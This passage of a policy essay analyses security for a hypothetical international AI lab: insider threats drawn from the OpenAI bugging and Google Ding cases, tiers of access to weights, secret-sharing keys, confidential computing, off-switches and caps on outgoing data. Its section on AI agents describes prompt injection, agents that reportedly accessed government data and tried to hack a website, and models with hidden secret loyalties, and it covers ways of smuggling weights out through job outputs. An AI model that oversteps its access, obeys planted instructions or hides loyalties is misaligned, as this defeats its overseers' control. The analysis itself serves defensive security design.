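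Knowing that something works also helps others build it. MacKenzie describes how Britain's 1952 test undermined the French belief that only a superpower could build a bomb. A joint lab that announced a new capability would encourage its rivals in the same way, however well it protected its methods.

Better methods account for only part of AI's progress. Researchers at Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that better methods had halved the computing needed for a given level of language performance about every eight months since 2012. They also found that more computing had contributed even more to progress. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT argued in 2025 that most of the gain from better methods came from changes that help mainly at large scale. If so, a member with big data centres would benefit most from what its secondees learned. Both estimates cover the years up to 2023,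 before the training method behind o1 became common.

Companies clearly think that staff take something valuable with them when they leave. In the summer of 2025 Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI and other rivals, and press reports put some pay packages at $100 million or more. The pay is weak evidence that Meta was buying knowledge of methods, since a famous researcher also attracts other recruits. That September Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired xAI staff to obtain trade secrets. OpenAI denied the allegation.

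According to press reports in early 2025, Chinese officials told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and DeepSeek held some employees' passports. A government this worried about losing know-how would probably hesitate to lend its best people to a lab abroad.

### Rules for people who leave

A cooling-off period stops a departing employee from joining a competitor for a set time. Google DeepMind reportedly pays some staff in Britain not to work for competitors for up to a year, while Californian law voids most such agreements. Where methods spread within months, a year's delay could make what an employee knows much less valuable to a rival company. It would do less to restrain a member state, because a secondee returns to work for the government that sent her, and its officials can talk to her informally during the cooling-off period.

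Lifetime secrecy duties work best for specific, identifiable information. A prosecutor can show that an engineer handed over a data recipe. It would be nearly impossible to show that she spotted a failing training run because of her years at the lab, and most people would think it unfair to punish her for it. The Americans had the same difficulty when they made the British leave their papers at Los Alamos, because the British still remembered the work.

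Rotating people out of sensitive jobs after a year or two limits how much skill each of them builds up, but it can backfire because each move means training a replacement. Someone who has worked on several teams could also fill in the kind of gaps that the British manual had. A lab would do better to keep a small, stable group on its most valuable methods, which requires jobs good enough that people stay in them.

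The evidence is mixed on whether good jobs keep experts from leaving. After the Soviet collapse, Western governments feared that unemployed weapons scientists would sell their skills to states like Iran. Physics Today's *learning to build the bomb* describes slow progress by the schemes to employ them, but the feared exodus did not happen, so something else may have kept most of them at home. Even one exception can matter. Dennis cites reports that a former Soviet weapons scientist taught Iranians to make components for fast detonators.

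The lab should also watch for contact from former employees, since Khan kept seeking centrifuge information from Urenco staff and contractors once he was in Pakistan. Employees need someone outside their own team to whom they can report concerns. Veerman only hinted cautiously at his worries to his manager because he knew the manager was on good terms with Khan. Every member's security office should receive such a report at the same time, so that no single government can hold it back for four years.

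### Members who join in order to learn

Many states would join a joint lab partly so that their researchers could learn to build models and then return home. Permanent posts would protect the lab by keeping the best researchers from leaving with what they know, but the states that helped pay for the lab would lose those researchers.

This objection is largely right, and the founding treaty should deal with it openly. The treaty could list skills that members may use freely at home, such as running large computing clusters and testing models for dangerous abilities. A second, shorter list could cover current training recipes, which members would promise not to use in national projects. Enforcement would be weak, so the second list should contain only what the lab can keep within a small group. A state that could not tolerate a partner learning to train advanced models should not build one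 with that partner.

Khan's network later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran and Libya, and perhaps to North Korea, according to Laufer. Members could accept that they will learn from one another and still agree to penalties for passing that knowledge to outsiders.

### When AI agents do the research

Equipment can replace skill. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. Laboratories at first each relied on a technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, and later bought a machine instead. But equipment is not always enough. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq bought specialised furnaces, presses and weapons-related software for its nuclear programme, but a shortage of skilled people still held the programme back.

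AI agents that run experiments could supply the skill as well as the equipment. They also leave records that human researchers rarely keep, including the failures. Suppose that agents run 10,000 experiments and store 100 kilobytes of notes on each:

10,000 × 100 kilobytes = 1 gigabyte

A cap of one megabit per second would slow the theft of a large model by months, but a thief could still copy out those notes in a little over two hours. The lab could keep fewer notes, but that would hurt its own research and any later investigation of tampering.

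AI agents could also make tacit knowledge easier to copy. If a lab trains an agent on years of its own experiments, the agent's weights may contain judgement that nobody has written down. Anyone with access to the weights can copy them, and a thief could use the skill without understanding it.

Human researchers would get less practice. A secondee who had spent three years supervising agents might take home less know-how than one who had done the experiments herself, so her government might start asking for a copy of the agent.

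## Insiders at AI companies and the controls on their access

A secondee who goes home knowing how to train a model may not have broken any rule. In two American criminal cases, however, prosecutors accuse AI company employees of breaking the law. One case concerns conversations in a meeting room, the other concerns files on chips and data centres, and neither is about weights.

### The recorder at OpenAI

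On 30 September 2026, an OpenAI team that searches the company's offices for listening devices found one in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had plugged it into the back of a television and hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

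On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with one count of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. He has not stood trial.

*FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) describes the main evidence against Alfozan. The FBI says that he used his wife's chatbot account to ask how to build and encrypt a recorder. It also says that a camera filmed him looking behind the television on 5 October, after OpenAI had removed the device. At about the same time, he allegedly left a bag containing his wallet, identification and a second recorder in another room. OpenAI says it restricted his access to systems and parts of the office while it worked with the FBI. Forlini calls his return to the room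 a breakdown in security. That may be harsh, since investigators could have wanted to see who came back for the device.

Prosecutors later added allegations about Saudi Arabia in a court filing, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), a summary of WIRED's reporting, includes his lawyers' replies.

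| Subject | What prosecutors allege | What the defence replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saudi contacts | A member of the royal family often messaged him in 2025 and 2026, trying to recruit him for a Saudi AI initiative | There is no evidence that he spied for Saudi Arabia |
| His travel plans | He had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October | He often bought one-way tickets because work sometimes called him back early |
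| His family's flight after the arrest | A Saudi military official booked and paid for it | His wife's brother-in-law, who works for the Saudi navy, booked it privately |
| The meeting room | He had no authority to use it or join meetings there | It was an open room where anybody could work |
| Electronics at his home | They included parts for recording devices | They were for home monitoring projects, including a smart litter box for the cat |

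Prosecutors told the court that he might have wanted to help his own business, a foreign government or both, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). The Saudi government does not appear to have answered the allegations publicly. Its consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover his entire bail bond, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The judge, Alex Tse, called the offer "problematic" and kept him in custody on 19 October.

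On 24 November Tse changed course and granted bail of $1 million, with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan stole trade secrets or worked as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors answered that their investigation was not over. They said his computer held dozens of recordings made at OpenAI throughout September, many of which might contain trade secrets (Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026), quoting CNBC). If that is right, some of the recordings were made weeks before anyone hid the device behind the television. No public evidence shows that any of the recordings reached Saudi Arabia.

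OpenAI says it has no sign that Alfozan improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data. Someone with a recorder would not need to, because even if a lab divides its files into compartments, its leaders have to discuss the whole project somewhere, and a recording of that discussion would include information the compartments were meant to separate. American deemed-export rules would not have helped either, because Alfozan was a permanent resident.

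### Linwei Ding and the Google files

Jurors at the trial of Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google, saw evidence that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The files described the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. Prosecutors said he told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

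The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* announced the first four charges against Ding in March 2024. The indictment described two methods that required little technical skill. Ding allegedly pasted text from Google's files into a note-taking app and converted the notes to PDFs before uploading them, and a colleague allegedly scanned his badge at a Google building while Ding was in China.

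In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, which required proof that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Chhabria found too little evidence of either, but he upheld the trade-secret convictions, each of which carries up to ten years in prison. The court had scheduled sentencing for 1 September. By October Ding was appealing and the State Department had sanctioned his business network (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

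Chhabria's ruling described the thefts as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That helped Ding on the espionage counts, but it gives a lab's security staff little reassurance, because his uploads went on for almost a year and a trained agent would probably have done better.

The ruling also shows how hard it is to prove that a thief was working for a government. A joint lab that required such proof before suspending a member would rarely suspend one. Its staff rules should therefore make the copying itself punishable, whoever was supposed to benefit.

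American prosecutors have proved at least once that a state recruited someone inside a large American technology company. In the US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged*, they accused two Twitter employees of giving Saudi officials private information about users, who included dissidents according to the department's case page, *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. In August 2022, a jury convicted one of them, Ahmad Abouammo, of acting as a Saudi agent, among other crimes, though that verdict is not evidence against Alfozan.

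### What companies do now

AI companies have started to borrow people and habits from intelligence services. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, summarises a Financial Times investigation published that November:

- OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put up turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices. A former FBI official runs its corporate security, and a former head of the NSA sits on its board.
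- Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff cannot enter. Even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.
- Anthropic has recruited from the American intelligence community for jobs that involve watching its own staff. It says it uses strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring.

Most of this information comes from the companies or from people who know their plans, so it describes the controls they have set up but not how well those controls work. OpenAI's sweep team found the recorder within about two days, but if prosecutors are right about the September recordings, someone had already been recording there for weeks.

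In a filing before it listed its shares in November, Anthropic also warned investors that it had already been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. It added that states and competitors could pressure people after they joined. A company can catch some false applicants by comparing their identity documents with official records. This would not work against a member state planting someone, because the state could issue genuine documents in a false name.

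A joint lab could easily copy physical controls such as turnstiles. Hiring former intelligence officers would be more awkward, because a former CIA officer who reassured the Americans might alarm the other participants. The lab could mix nationalities in its security team and ensure that no single state's former officers run the monitoring alone.

The United States appears to have no general rule on how AI companies must vet their staff. People who work on classified government contracts need clearances, but most AI researchers do not do such work. The June 2026 export directive to Anthropic came closest, but it sorted employees by citizenship and immigration status rather than trustworthiness. Former officials told Congress in July that American agencies had fallen behind China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).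 After Alfozan's arrest, DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, reported that researchers wanted companies to tighten employees' access to sensitive information, which for now is mostly up to the companies.

### Who needs the weights

"Access to the model" can mean different things. Someone with query access sends the model questions and reads its answers. Someone with job access submits code that runs on the weights inside a protected system and gets back only the results. Someone with raw access can open the weights file and copy it.

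Most people in an AI lab could do their jobs without raw access. The table uses illustrative numbers to show how an invented lab with 1,000 technical staff might divide access.

| Team | People with raw access | What everyone else on the team would use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training, which runs the main training on huge amounts of data | 10, to repair damaged saves of the weights | Job access, with charts and error messages from each run |
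| Evaluation, which tests for dangerous abilities | None | Queries, including to a version without safeguards, and a service that retrains the model on their examples |
| Serving, which runs the finished model for users | 10, to load the weights onto the machines | A file of random numbers with the same layout as the weights, for most speed tests |
| Safety research | None | Queries for studying behaviour, job access for studying the model's internal workings, and raw access to older, weaker models |
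| Computer administration and security | 30, working in pairs | Machines that do not hold the weights |

The total is 50 people, a little above the low tens some of RAND's experts wanted. Administrators are the hardest group to reduce. They repair the machines that enforce everyone else's limits, so they can often bypass those limits.

Job access also leaks weights if the lab designs it badly. A researcher could write code that hides pieces of the weights in a chart or an error message. The lab therefore has to review the code, restrict what the job returns and cap how much data can leave. These controls are hardest to apply to researchers who study a model's internal workings, because their legitimate results can be very large files. Queries carry a smaller risk, but someone who can send millions of them could use the answers for distillation.

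These controls don't protect methods very well, because nearly everyone in pre-training needs to read the training code and many need the results of earlier experiments. Ding's files concerned methods. The lab could split the methods between teams, for example by keeping data recipes from the people who tune the chips, but whoever repairs failed runs would still need to see both.

### How many people is too many

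A simple sum shows why the number of people matters. Suppose that each person with access has a 0.5% chance of being an agent, and that one person's chance does not depend on anyone else's. The chance that a group of *n* people contains at least one agent is then:

1 − 0.995ⁿ

For 1,000 people this comes to about 99%. For 50 people it is 22%.

The 0.5% rate is made up, since nobody knows the true one. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one agent would be 63% in a group of 1,000 and 5% in a group of 50. Even if better vetting halved the rate to 0.25%, a group of 1,000 would still have a 92% chance of containing an agent. Cutting the access list to 50 people would reduce the chance far more, and a lab can check the length of a list much more easily than the quality of its vetting.

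The calculation assumes that agents turn up at random, as they might if outsiders approached individual employees. But a member state that places staff chooses whom to send, and it can ask for the posts that give the best access.

Suppose instead that seven states share the lab, that each has a 10% chance of deciding to spy, and that each has at least one person with raw access. The chance that at least one state has an agent there is:

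1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52%

The chance that at least one person with raw access is a state's placed agent depends on how many states have seats on the access list, and is the same whether the list has 50 people or 1,000. A shorter list limits how many agents a state can place and makes the remaining people easier to watch. But it lowers the chance of a placed agent only if some states give up their seats, which they may refuse to do.

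The same problem affects the common rule that two people must be present for sensitive work. If 0.5% of people at the lab were agents, spread at random, the chance that both members of a pair were agents would be 1 in 40,000. But two secondees from a state that has decided to spy could easily both be agents. The lab should therefore pair people from different states, preferably states that do not trust each other much, and not let anyone choose their partner.

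### What the controls cost

Nobody appears to have measured how much compartments slow an AI lab down. Pre-training staff would lose time waiting for approvals and asking colleagues to look at files they could not open. Safety researchers might lose more, because if they could work freely only on older models, they might miss a problem that first appears in the newest one. A joint lab could reduce the delay by approving routine code automatically and keeping human reviewers for unusual requests.

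Strict controls also put people off. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, OpenAI paid Alfozan a $385,000 salary and gave him a profit-sharing package worth $2.2 million. A joint lab would have to compete with offers like that while asking recruits to accept searches, monitored computers and questions about their relatives. It would probably lose some of its best candidates, especially those who want to publish their work.

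Monitoring will produce false accusations too. Suppose five of the lab's 1,000 technical staff are agents, and a monitoring system flags 80% of agents and 1% of innocent employees. It would flag four agents and about ten innocent employees. If investigators looked mainly at one nationality, most of the innocent people under suspicion would come from that group.

Alfozan and Ding are both foreign nationals, but two cases are a very small sample and weak evidence for watching foreign staff more closely. The FBI also treats protecting American AI as a counterintelligence priority, so it has more reason to look for foreign suspects than for an American who sells secrets to a competitor. Most of the lab's alerts should concern actions that are suspicious whoever does them, like uploading files to a personal account or entering a room without permission.

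### AI agents with staff access

AI agents now do some of the work that used to require an engineer with a login. An agent that fixes failed training runs may need to read the code, the data and the logs. If it runs under an engineer's account, it can usually open whatever the engineer can.

AI agents have some advantages over human staff. They have no relatives whom a government could threaten and no debts that anyone could offer to pay off. If an agent repaired damaged weights inside the protected system, the lab could give fewer people raw access. OpenAI says it used its own models to understand the recorder and work out who had planted it.

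An attacker can hide instructions in a document or web page that an AI agent reads while working, and the agent may follow them. Agents also sometimes overstep without an attacker's involvement. Nextgov reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from two American government agencies and tried to hack an education website. An agent that searched for information in the same way inside a lab could enter several compartments before anyone noticed.

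AI office assistants are a less obvious weak point. The FBI says that Alfozan used a "productivity tool" to look up meeting rooms, calendars and the places where OpenAI's leaders met. That tool may or may not have used AI, but an AI assistant that can search every calendar and document will bypass a lab's internal access limits unless it checks what each user is allowed to see.

The calculation used for human insiders does not work for AI agents, because the risks from copies of one model are not independent. If a model has a 0.5% chance of having a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve one person, group or state, running 1,000 copies leaves that chance at 0.5%. But if the loyalty is there, all 1,000 copies have it. Asking a second copy to approve the first one's work would therefore add very little protection. The second approval should come from a person or from a model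 that another developer trained separately.

A lab can also give each agent its own account, open only the files its current task requires, and close the account when the task ends. This is easier with agents than with human staff, who would object to asking for new permissions several times a day. But if the lab ran its agents on a commercial model from one member state, the model's developer would have something like an employee in every compartment, and that state's government might be able to compel the developer to help.

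## Who holds the weights: one site, split keys or a copy for each member

Even if a lab lets only a few dozen people open the weights file, the file has to be stored on machines in some country, and that country's government can send police or soldiers to seize it. The lab could keep the weights at one site and trust the host country, split the decryption key among its members, or give every member a copy.

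### One site under American guard

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading AI companies. The allies would help pay for very large computing clusters in the United States, and the American national security community would run the clusters' physical, cyber and personnel security. Belfield expects the American government to make the decisions and to notify or consult the others, and cites the F-35 programme as a model.

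A single site is the easiest to guard, because the lab has one fence to patrol and one group of staff to vet. Belfield ranks an allied project below a purely national one for security but above a private company, a ranking based on judgement rather than measurement.

American vetting could shut out the partners' experts. Belfield notes that many government facilities require staff to be citizens and to have no close relatives in hostile states. In a talk titled *Security*, Thiergart (2025), a leader of the task force behind the SL5 draft, called American clearances too slow for the AI industry, which relies heavily on foreign staff.

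The allies would have little protection against the host, since their main threat would be to leave. Belfield points out that they also control supplies the United States needs, such as Dutch chip-making equipment and Taiwanese chip factories. This leverage works slowly, because halting shipments would delay the next data centre but would not stop the existing one from running the model.

### The "Intelsat for AGI" terms

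Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out terms that would restrain the host more. Forethought is a research organisation, and it presents the proposal as work in progress. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Four of the terms matter most for security:

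- **Votes.** The United States gets 52% and the other eight founders share 15%. Major decisions, such as releasing the weights, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.
- **Data centres.** Half the computing power is in the United States and the rest is in other founding states.
- **Off-switches.** The leaders of every founding member have access to switches that shut the data centres down.
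- **Weights.** "If technically feasible", the project encrypts the weights, gives each founder a part, and decrypts them only if two-thirds of the founders agree.

Forethought included the off-switches and the encryption to stop the United States from taking full control after the project succeeds.

The voting rules resemble those of the original Intelsat. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions needed another 12.5%, so it had to get support from some European members. Such rules restrain a host only while it obeys them. Intelsat's members also got free access to its inventions and technical data, but a secret AI lab could not share as much.

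Spreading the data centres across countries also makes training harder. Thiergart and colleagues confine each weight enclave to a single facility and would send large transfers between enclaves on encrypted disks, which they warn might make training across distant sites infeasible. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took about twice as long to train when the work was spread out. The project might therefore train each model at one site and use the others to run it.

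### How to split a key

The newsletter version of Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing or a similar method in a footnote. This form of threshold secret sharing splits a key so that a set number of holders can rebuild it, but any smaller group learns nothing about it.

Suppose that the key is 7 and that any two of three members should be able to recover it. The lab picks a random slope, in this case 3, and uses it to define a line that starts at 7:

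y = 7 + 3x (modulo 17)

"Modulo 17" means the numbers wrap round to 0 after 16, much like the hours on a clock. The lab then gives each member one point on the line.

| Member | x | Share (y) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 13 |
| C | 3 | 16 |

Any two members can work out the slope and follow the line back to x = 0, where y is the key. For example, A and B see y rise by 3 in one step, so the key is 10 − 3 = 7. B and C find the same slope and calculate 13 − 6 = 7. A and C see y rise by 6 over two steps, which is again 3 per step and gives the same key.

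On its own, A knows only that the key and the slope add up to 10. The key could be 7 with a slope of 3, or 4 with a slope of 6. It could also be 12 with a slope of 15, because 27 wraps round to 10. Every key from 0 to 16 fits exactly one slope, so A can't rule out any of them from its share.

A real key might be a 78-digit number, and a higher threshold needs a curve instead of a line. To require six of the nine shares, the lab would choose a curve that takes at least six points to determine. Five colluding founders would therefore learn nothing about the key. But any four could block use of the model by withholding their shares, because only five would remain.

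| Members needed, out of nine | Largest group that learns nothing | Smallest group that can block use | Shares the lab can afford to lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 9 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

Raising the threshold makes secret collusion harder, but it also makes it easier to lock everyone out or lose the model by accident.

Equal shares also don't match Forethought's unequal votes. Six founders could decrypt the weights without the United States, although they could never win a two-thirds vote without its 52%. The United States would probably insist that decryption always require its share. The lab could arrange this by splitting the key into two parts, both required, then giving one to the United States and dividing the other among the remaining eight founders.

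Whoever creates the key could also keep a copy. *HE-OFT* (2026), which describes a way to train a model jointly on private data, uses an existing technique that avoids this risk. Each party makes its own share, so the whole key never exists in one place. To decrypt something, enough parties must each contribute a partial result, and they can arrange for only one chosen recipient to read the decrypted result.

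### Why the host can still reach a running model

Even if the members split the decryption key, some machine has to hold the decrypted weights while the model runs, because chips need the actual weights to do the computation. *MOSAIC-FL, a micro-service based privacy-preserving framework with application to genomics* (2026) describes a small working system in which several institutions train a model together. Once enough of them have contributed their partial decryptions, any one of them can recover the entire model.

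In a joint lab, the machine with the decrypted weights would be in the host state, so the host could seize the model within hours of the members unlocking it.

The lab could instead split the model itself. In *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), each participant holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next participant. The method keeps changing the layers so that pieces collected at different times do not fit together. But participants who pooled all their pieces from the same moment would still have the full model.

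Distance would also slow a split model down. Suppose that the pieces are in nine countries and that each is 6,000 kilometres from the next. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so each hop takes 0.03 seconds. The signal has to go all the way round for every token:

9 × 0.03 seconds = 0.27 seconds

A user would get fewer than four tokens a second even if the computing took no time. If one country withdrew and nobody else had its piece, the model would stop working.

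### Confidential computing and its limits

Confidential computing hides data from the people who run a machine. The processor keeps the data in a protected area that administrators cannot read, and proves to others which software is running. A joint lab could combine this with a split key:

1. The members agree on the exact software that may run the model.
2. When a machine starts, its processor calculates a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key traceable to the manufacturer.
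3. The members check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the agreed software.
4. If the two match, six members send their key shares in a form that only that machine can read.
5. The machine rebuilds the key and decrypts the weights inside the protected area.

Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips already support much of this. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), they encrypt data travelling between processors and release a session's keys only after the checks succeed. The weights in the chip's main memory are less secure. *CloakLM* (2026) notes that access rules stop unauthorised software from reading this memory, but the chip does not encrypt it because decrypting the weights at every use would slow it down too much.

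These measures would stop a curious administrator but offer much less protection against a government that holds the hardware. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on a system from the chip company AMD, explains that the design trusts whoever hosts a running machine not to attack it physically. Researchers have carried out such attacks, for instance by inserting a device between the processor and its memory. The risk is reasonable for a bank renting servers from a cloud company, but not for a joint lab that fears its host.

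Members would have to trust the manufacturer too. If the American government could make an American chip company sign a false fingerprint, the other founders might send their key shares to a machine running different software.

*The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that a remote user of a large Blackwell system could confirm that the processors were in confidential mode, but could not verify the software that manages the links between chips or how it routes data. Thiergart and colleagues add that current systems cannot stop someone from combining several approved operations to leak data. Even a perfect fingerprint shows only which program is running, and that program may have a flaw.

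### Sealed hardware and encrypted computation

Gekker and colleagues argue that confidential computing was not designed to withstand sustained attacks by the most capable states. They propose a "secure weight module", a whole AI processor inside a tamper-resistant case. The lab would load the weights into write-once memory, and the module would then accept only requests to run the model. If someone tried to open the case, the module would erase its secrets.

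Similar devices already guard encryption keys, but they contain much simpler chips. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms that developing tamper resistance against a major state would take 18 months to four years. They think the complete module is probably several years from production. Someone would also have to control the module's keys. In confidential computing the manufacturer usually does this, but a joint lab could split control among its members.

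A module with write-once memory would protect a finished model but not one in training, because training changes the weights constantly. The host could still take the weights before the lab sealed them in the module.

Fully homomorphic encryption lets computers work on data without decrypting it. In principle, it could leave the host with nothing useful to seize, but it is still far too slow. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that ran a language model with 8 billion parameters on encrypted questions and took 43 seconds to produce the first token. Without the system's compression, the model would have needed 112 terabytes of memory.

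A model with a trillion parameters is 125 times larger, so its first token would take about an hour and a half if the delay grew in proportion. *Cerium* also encrypts only the user's question, and the server holds the weights in readable form. Encrypting the weights as well would normally require more computation.

*PrivDNN* (2026) reduces the work by encrypting only some of a model's weights. Attackers who tried to replace the encrypted weights by retraining usually got a noticeably worse model, but they had little data. A member state with its own data centres and researchers would probably do better.

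### Shared off-switches

If the lab cannot prevent the host from reaching the weights, off-switches might at least prevent it from using the data centre. A switch that relies on a "stop" signal is easy to defeat, because the host can cut the cable first. It would be safer for the chips to stop unless they kept receiving permission to run. Belfield describes a part on the chip that would slow or disable it without regular signed approval from another party. A lab could require six of the nine founders to renew that approval every day.

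These features need years of development, and a host with physical access to the chips could try to bypass them. An off-switch also wouldn't protect weights that the host has already copied, and the United States has plenty of other data centres that could run a stolen copy. The switch would work best against a host that needed those particular machines to train the next model.

Forethought does not specify whether one founder could shut everything down alone. That would make the project fragile. Suppose that each founder has a 2% chance per year of using the switch by mistake or in an unrelated quarrel, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one shutdown in a year is then:

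1 − 0.98⁹ ≈ 17%

Requiring several founders to agree would reduce this risk, but it would also let a host with a few close allies prevent a shutdown. Forethought concedes that the United States might refuse shared switches, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them. Founders could most easily destroy chips on their own territory, so this would do little about the half of the computing power in the United States.

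### Limits on outgoing data

The members all want to stop outside thieves and dishonest staff. The caps on outgoing data described in the RAND report and the SL5 draft would help with both, but a cap has to be high enough to let the model's answers through.

A token of text takes up about four bytes. At 10,000 tokens a second, the answers come to:

10,000 × 4 bytes × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 gigabytes a day

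The table shows how long a thief would need to send out a trillion-parameter model if the cap on outgoing data were just high enough to deliver answers to users at 50 tokens a second each.

| Tokens per second | Users at one time | Cap per day | Full copy (1 terabyte) | Rough copy (125 gigabytes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 200 | 3.5 gigabytes | 290 days | 36 days |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 35 gigabytes | 29 days | 4 days |
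| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 346 gigabytes | 3 days | 9 hours |

The rough copy stores each parameter in one bit instead of one byte. It would probably perform worse than the original, but it might still be worth stealing.

A thief who used the whole allowance would leave no room for real answers, so someone would notice. A thief who hid the copying in 1% of the traffic would need 100 times as long, or about 79 years for a full copy at the lowest rate and 290 days at the highest.

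*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that the lab could tighten the cap by compressing the answers, since text usually compresses much better than weights. If each token took one byte instead of four, sending a terabyte out at the lowest rate would take more than three years. The paper also suggests having a weaker model write the full replies, with the strongest model answering only very short questions from it.

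Caps therefore suit a lab that uses its model mainly for its own research, and would protect much less in a lab that served nine governments and their companies. Extra sites also weaken caps, because a thief with access to nine sites could take a different ninth of the weights from each. At the lowest rate, this would cut the time needed to steal a full copy from 290 days to 32.

The host could simply remove the cap.

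### A copy for every member

Belfield also considers sending the finished weights to a licensed company or agency in each member state and compares this to a central plant that ships enriched uranium to power stations under international supervision. Uranium is easier to supervise because inspectors can measure how much is missing, whereas copying the weights leaves the original unchanged.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping weights at a small number of sites, because monitoring how a model is used requires monitoring every place it runs. A member with its own copy could remove the safeguards or retrain the model for military work, and its partners might never find out.

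More copies also give outsiders more chances to steal the weights. A capable thief would choose the least secure site, so the model would be only as safe as that site.

In return, no member could cut another off from a model it already had, and a fire at one site would do little harm. But the copies would arrive only after training, so the state that hosted the training run would have the weights first and could refuse to share them.

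### Choosing between the designs

| Design | Theft by outsiders | Seizure by the host | Lock-out | Accidental loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One site | Easiest to prevent, if the host is competent | The host already controls everything | The host can cut off every other member | Serious, unless backups exist elsewhere |
| Split key, several sites | More sites to guard, but encrypted files are useless without the key | Possible whenever the model is running | Any four founders can block decryption | The key survives the loss of three shares |
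| A copy for each member | As weak as the least secure member | Possible during training, but of little use afterwards | Affects only future models | Very unlikely |

A split key does little to prevent seizure, even though that is Forethought's main reason for proposing it. It would be more useful against lock-out. A lab could train and run its model at one site and regularly send every founder an encrypted backup, with a key that needed six of the nine shares. If the host seized the site, the other eight founders could rebuild the key without the host's share and run the backup on their own machines. The host would still have its copy of the model.

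A backup with a split key would let the other founders act without the host only if the host had no veto over the key and the others had enough chips. Forethought's plan to put half the computing power outside the United States would help with the second condition. If six shares of the key were enough to open the backup, any six founders could do so secretly. Requiring seven would make this harder, and the other eight founders could still open the backup without the host even if one of them lost its share.

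A state that could not accept the host having the model at all should not rely on any of these designs yet. It would need a host it trusted, or one that could do little with the weights. A small country with few other data centres would gain less from seizing the model and have more to fear from its partners' anger. But it would probably be worse at keeping out foreign spies, so the partners might have to help guard the site.

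## What members can inspect without taking the model

Members that leave the weights with a host state will still want to check what they paid for. They will ask whether the model is safe, whether the lab used its computers as promised, and whether the host runs the same model that it showed them. Three claims, each easy to believe, make this difficult:

1. Member states will not fund a model they cannot check.
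2. Checking a model requires access to it.
3. A state with access can steal the model or its methods.

If all three are true, a lab must either lose its members' money or risk its secrets. Each proposed solution is meant to weaken one of the three.

| Claim | How a lab could get round it | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members won't fund what they can't check | Admit only states that trust the host | Excludes rivals, and trust can end |
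| Checking requires access | Let a neutral evaluator or jointly approved software do the checking and report only the result | Members have to trust the evaluator or the software |
| Access can become theft | Supervise inspectors, limit what they take out and penalise copying | Inspectors remember what they see |

Eight allies paid for the F-35 without getting its source code, which is evidence against the claim about funding. But they could fly the aircraft, and rival states would be less willing to pay on trust. The most promising approach is probably to find checks that let a member answer a question while learning very little else about the model.

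### Five levels of access

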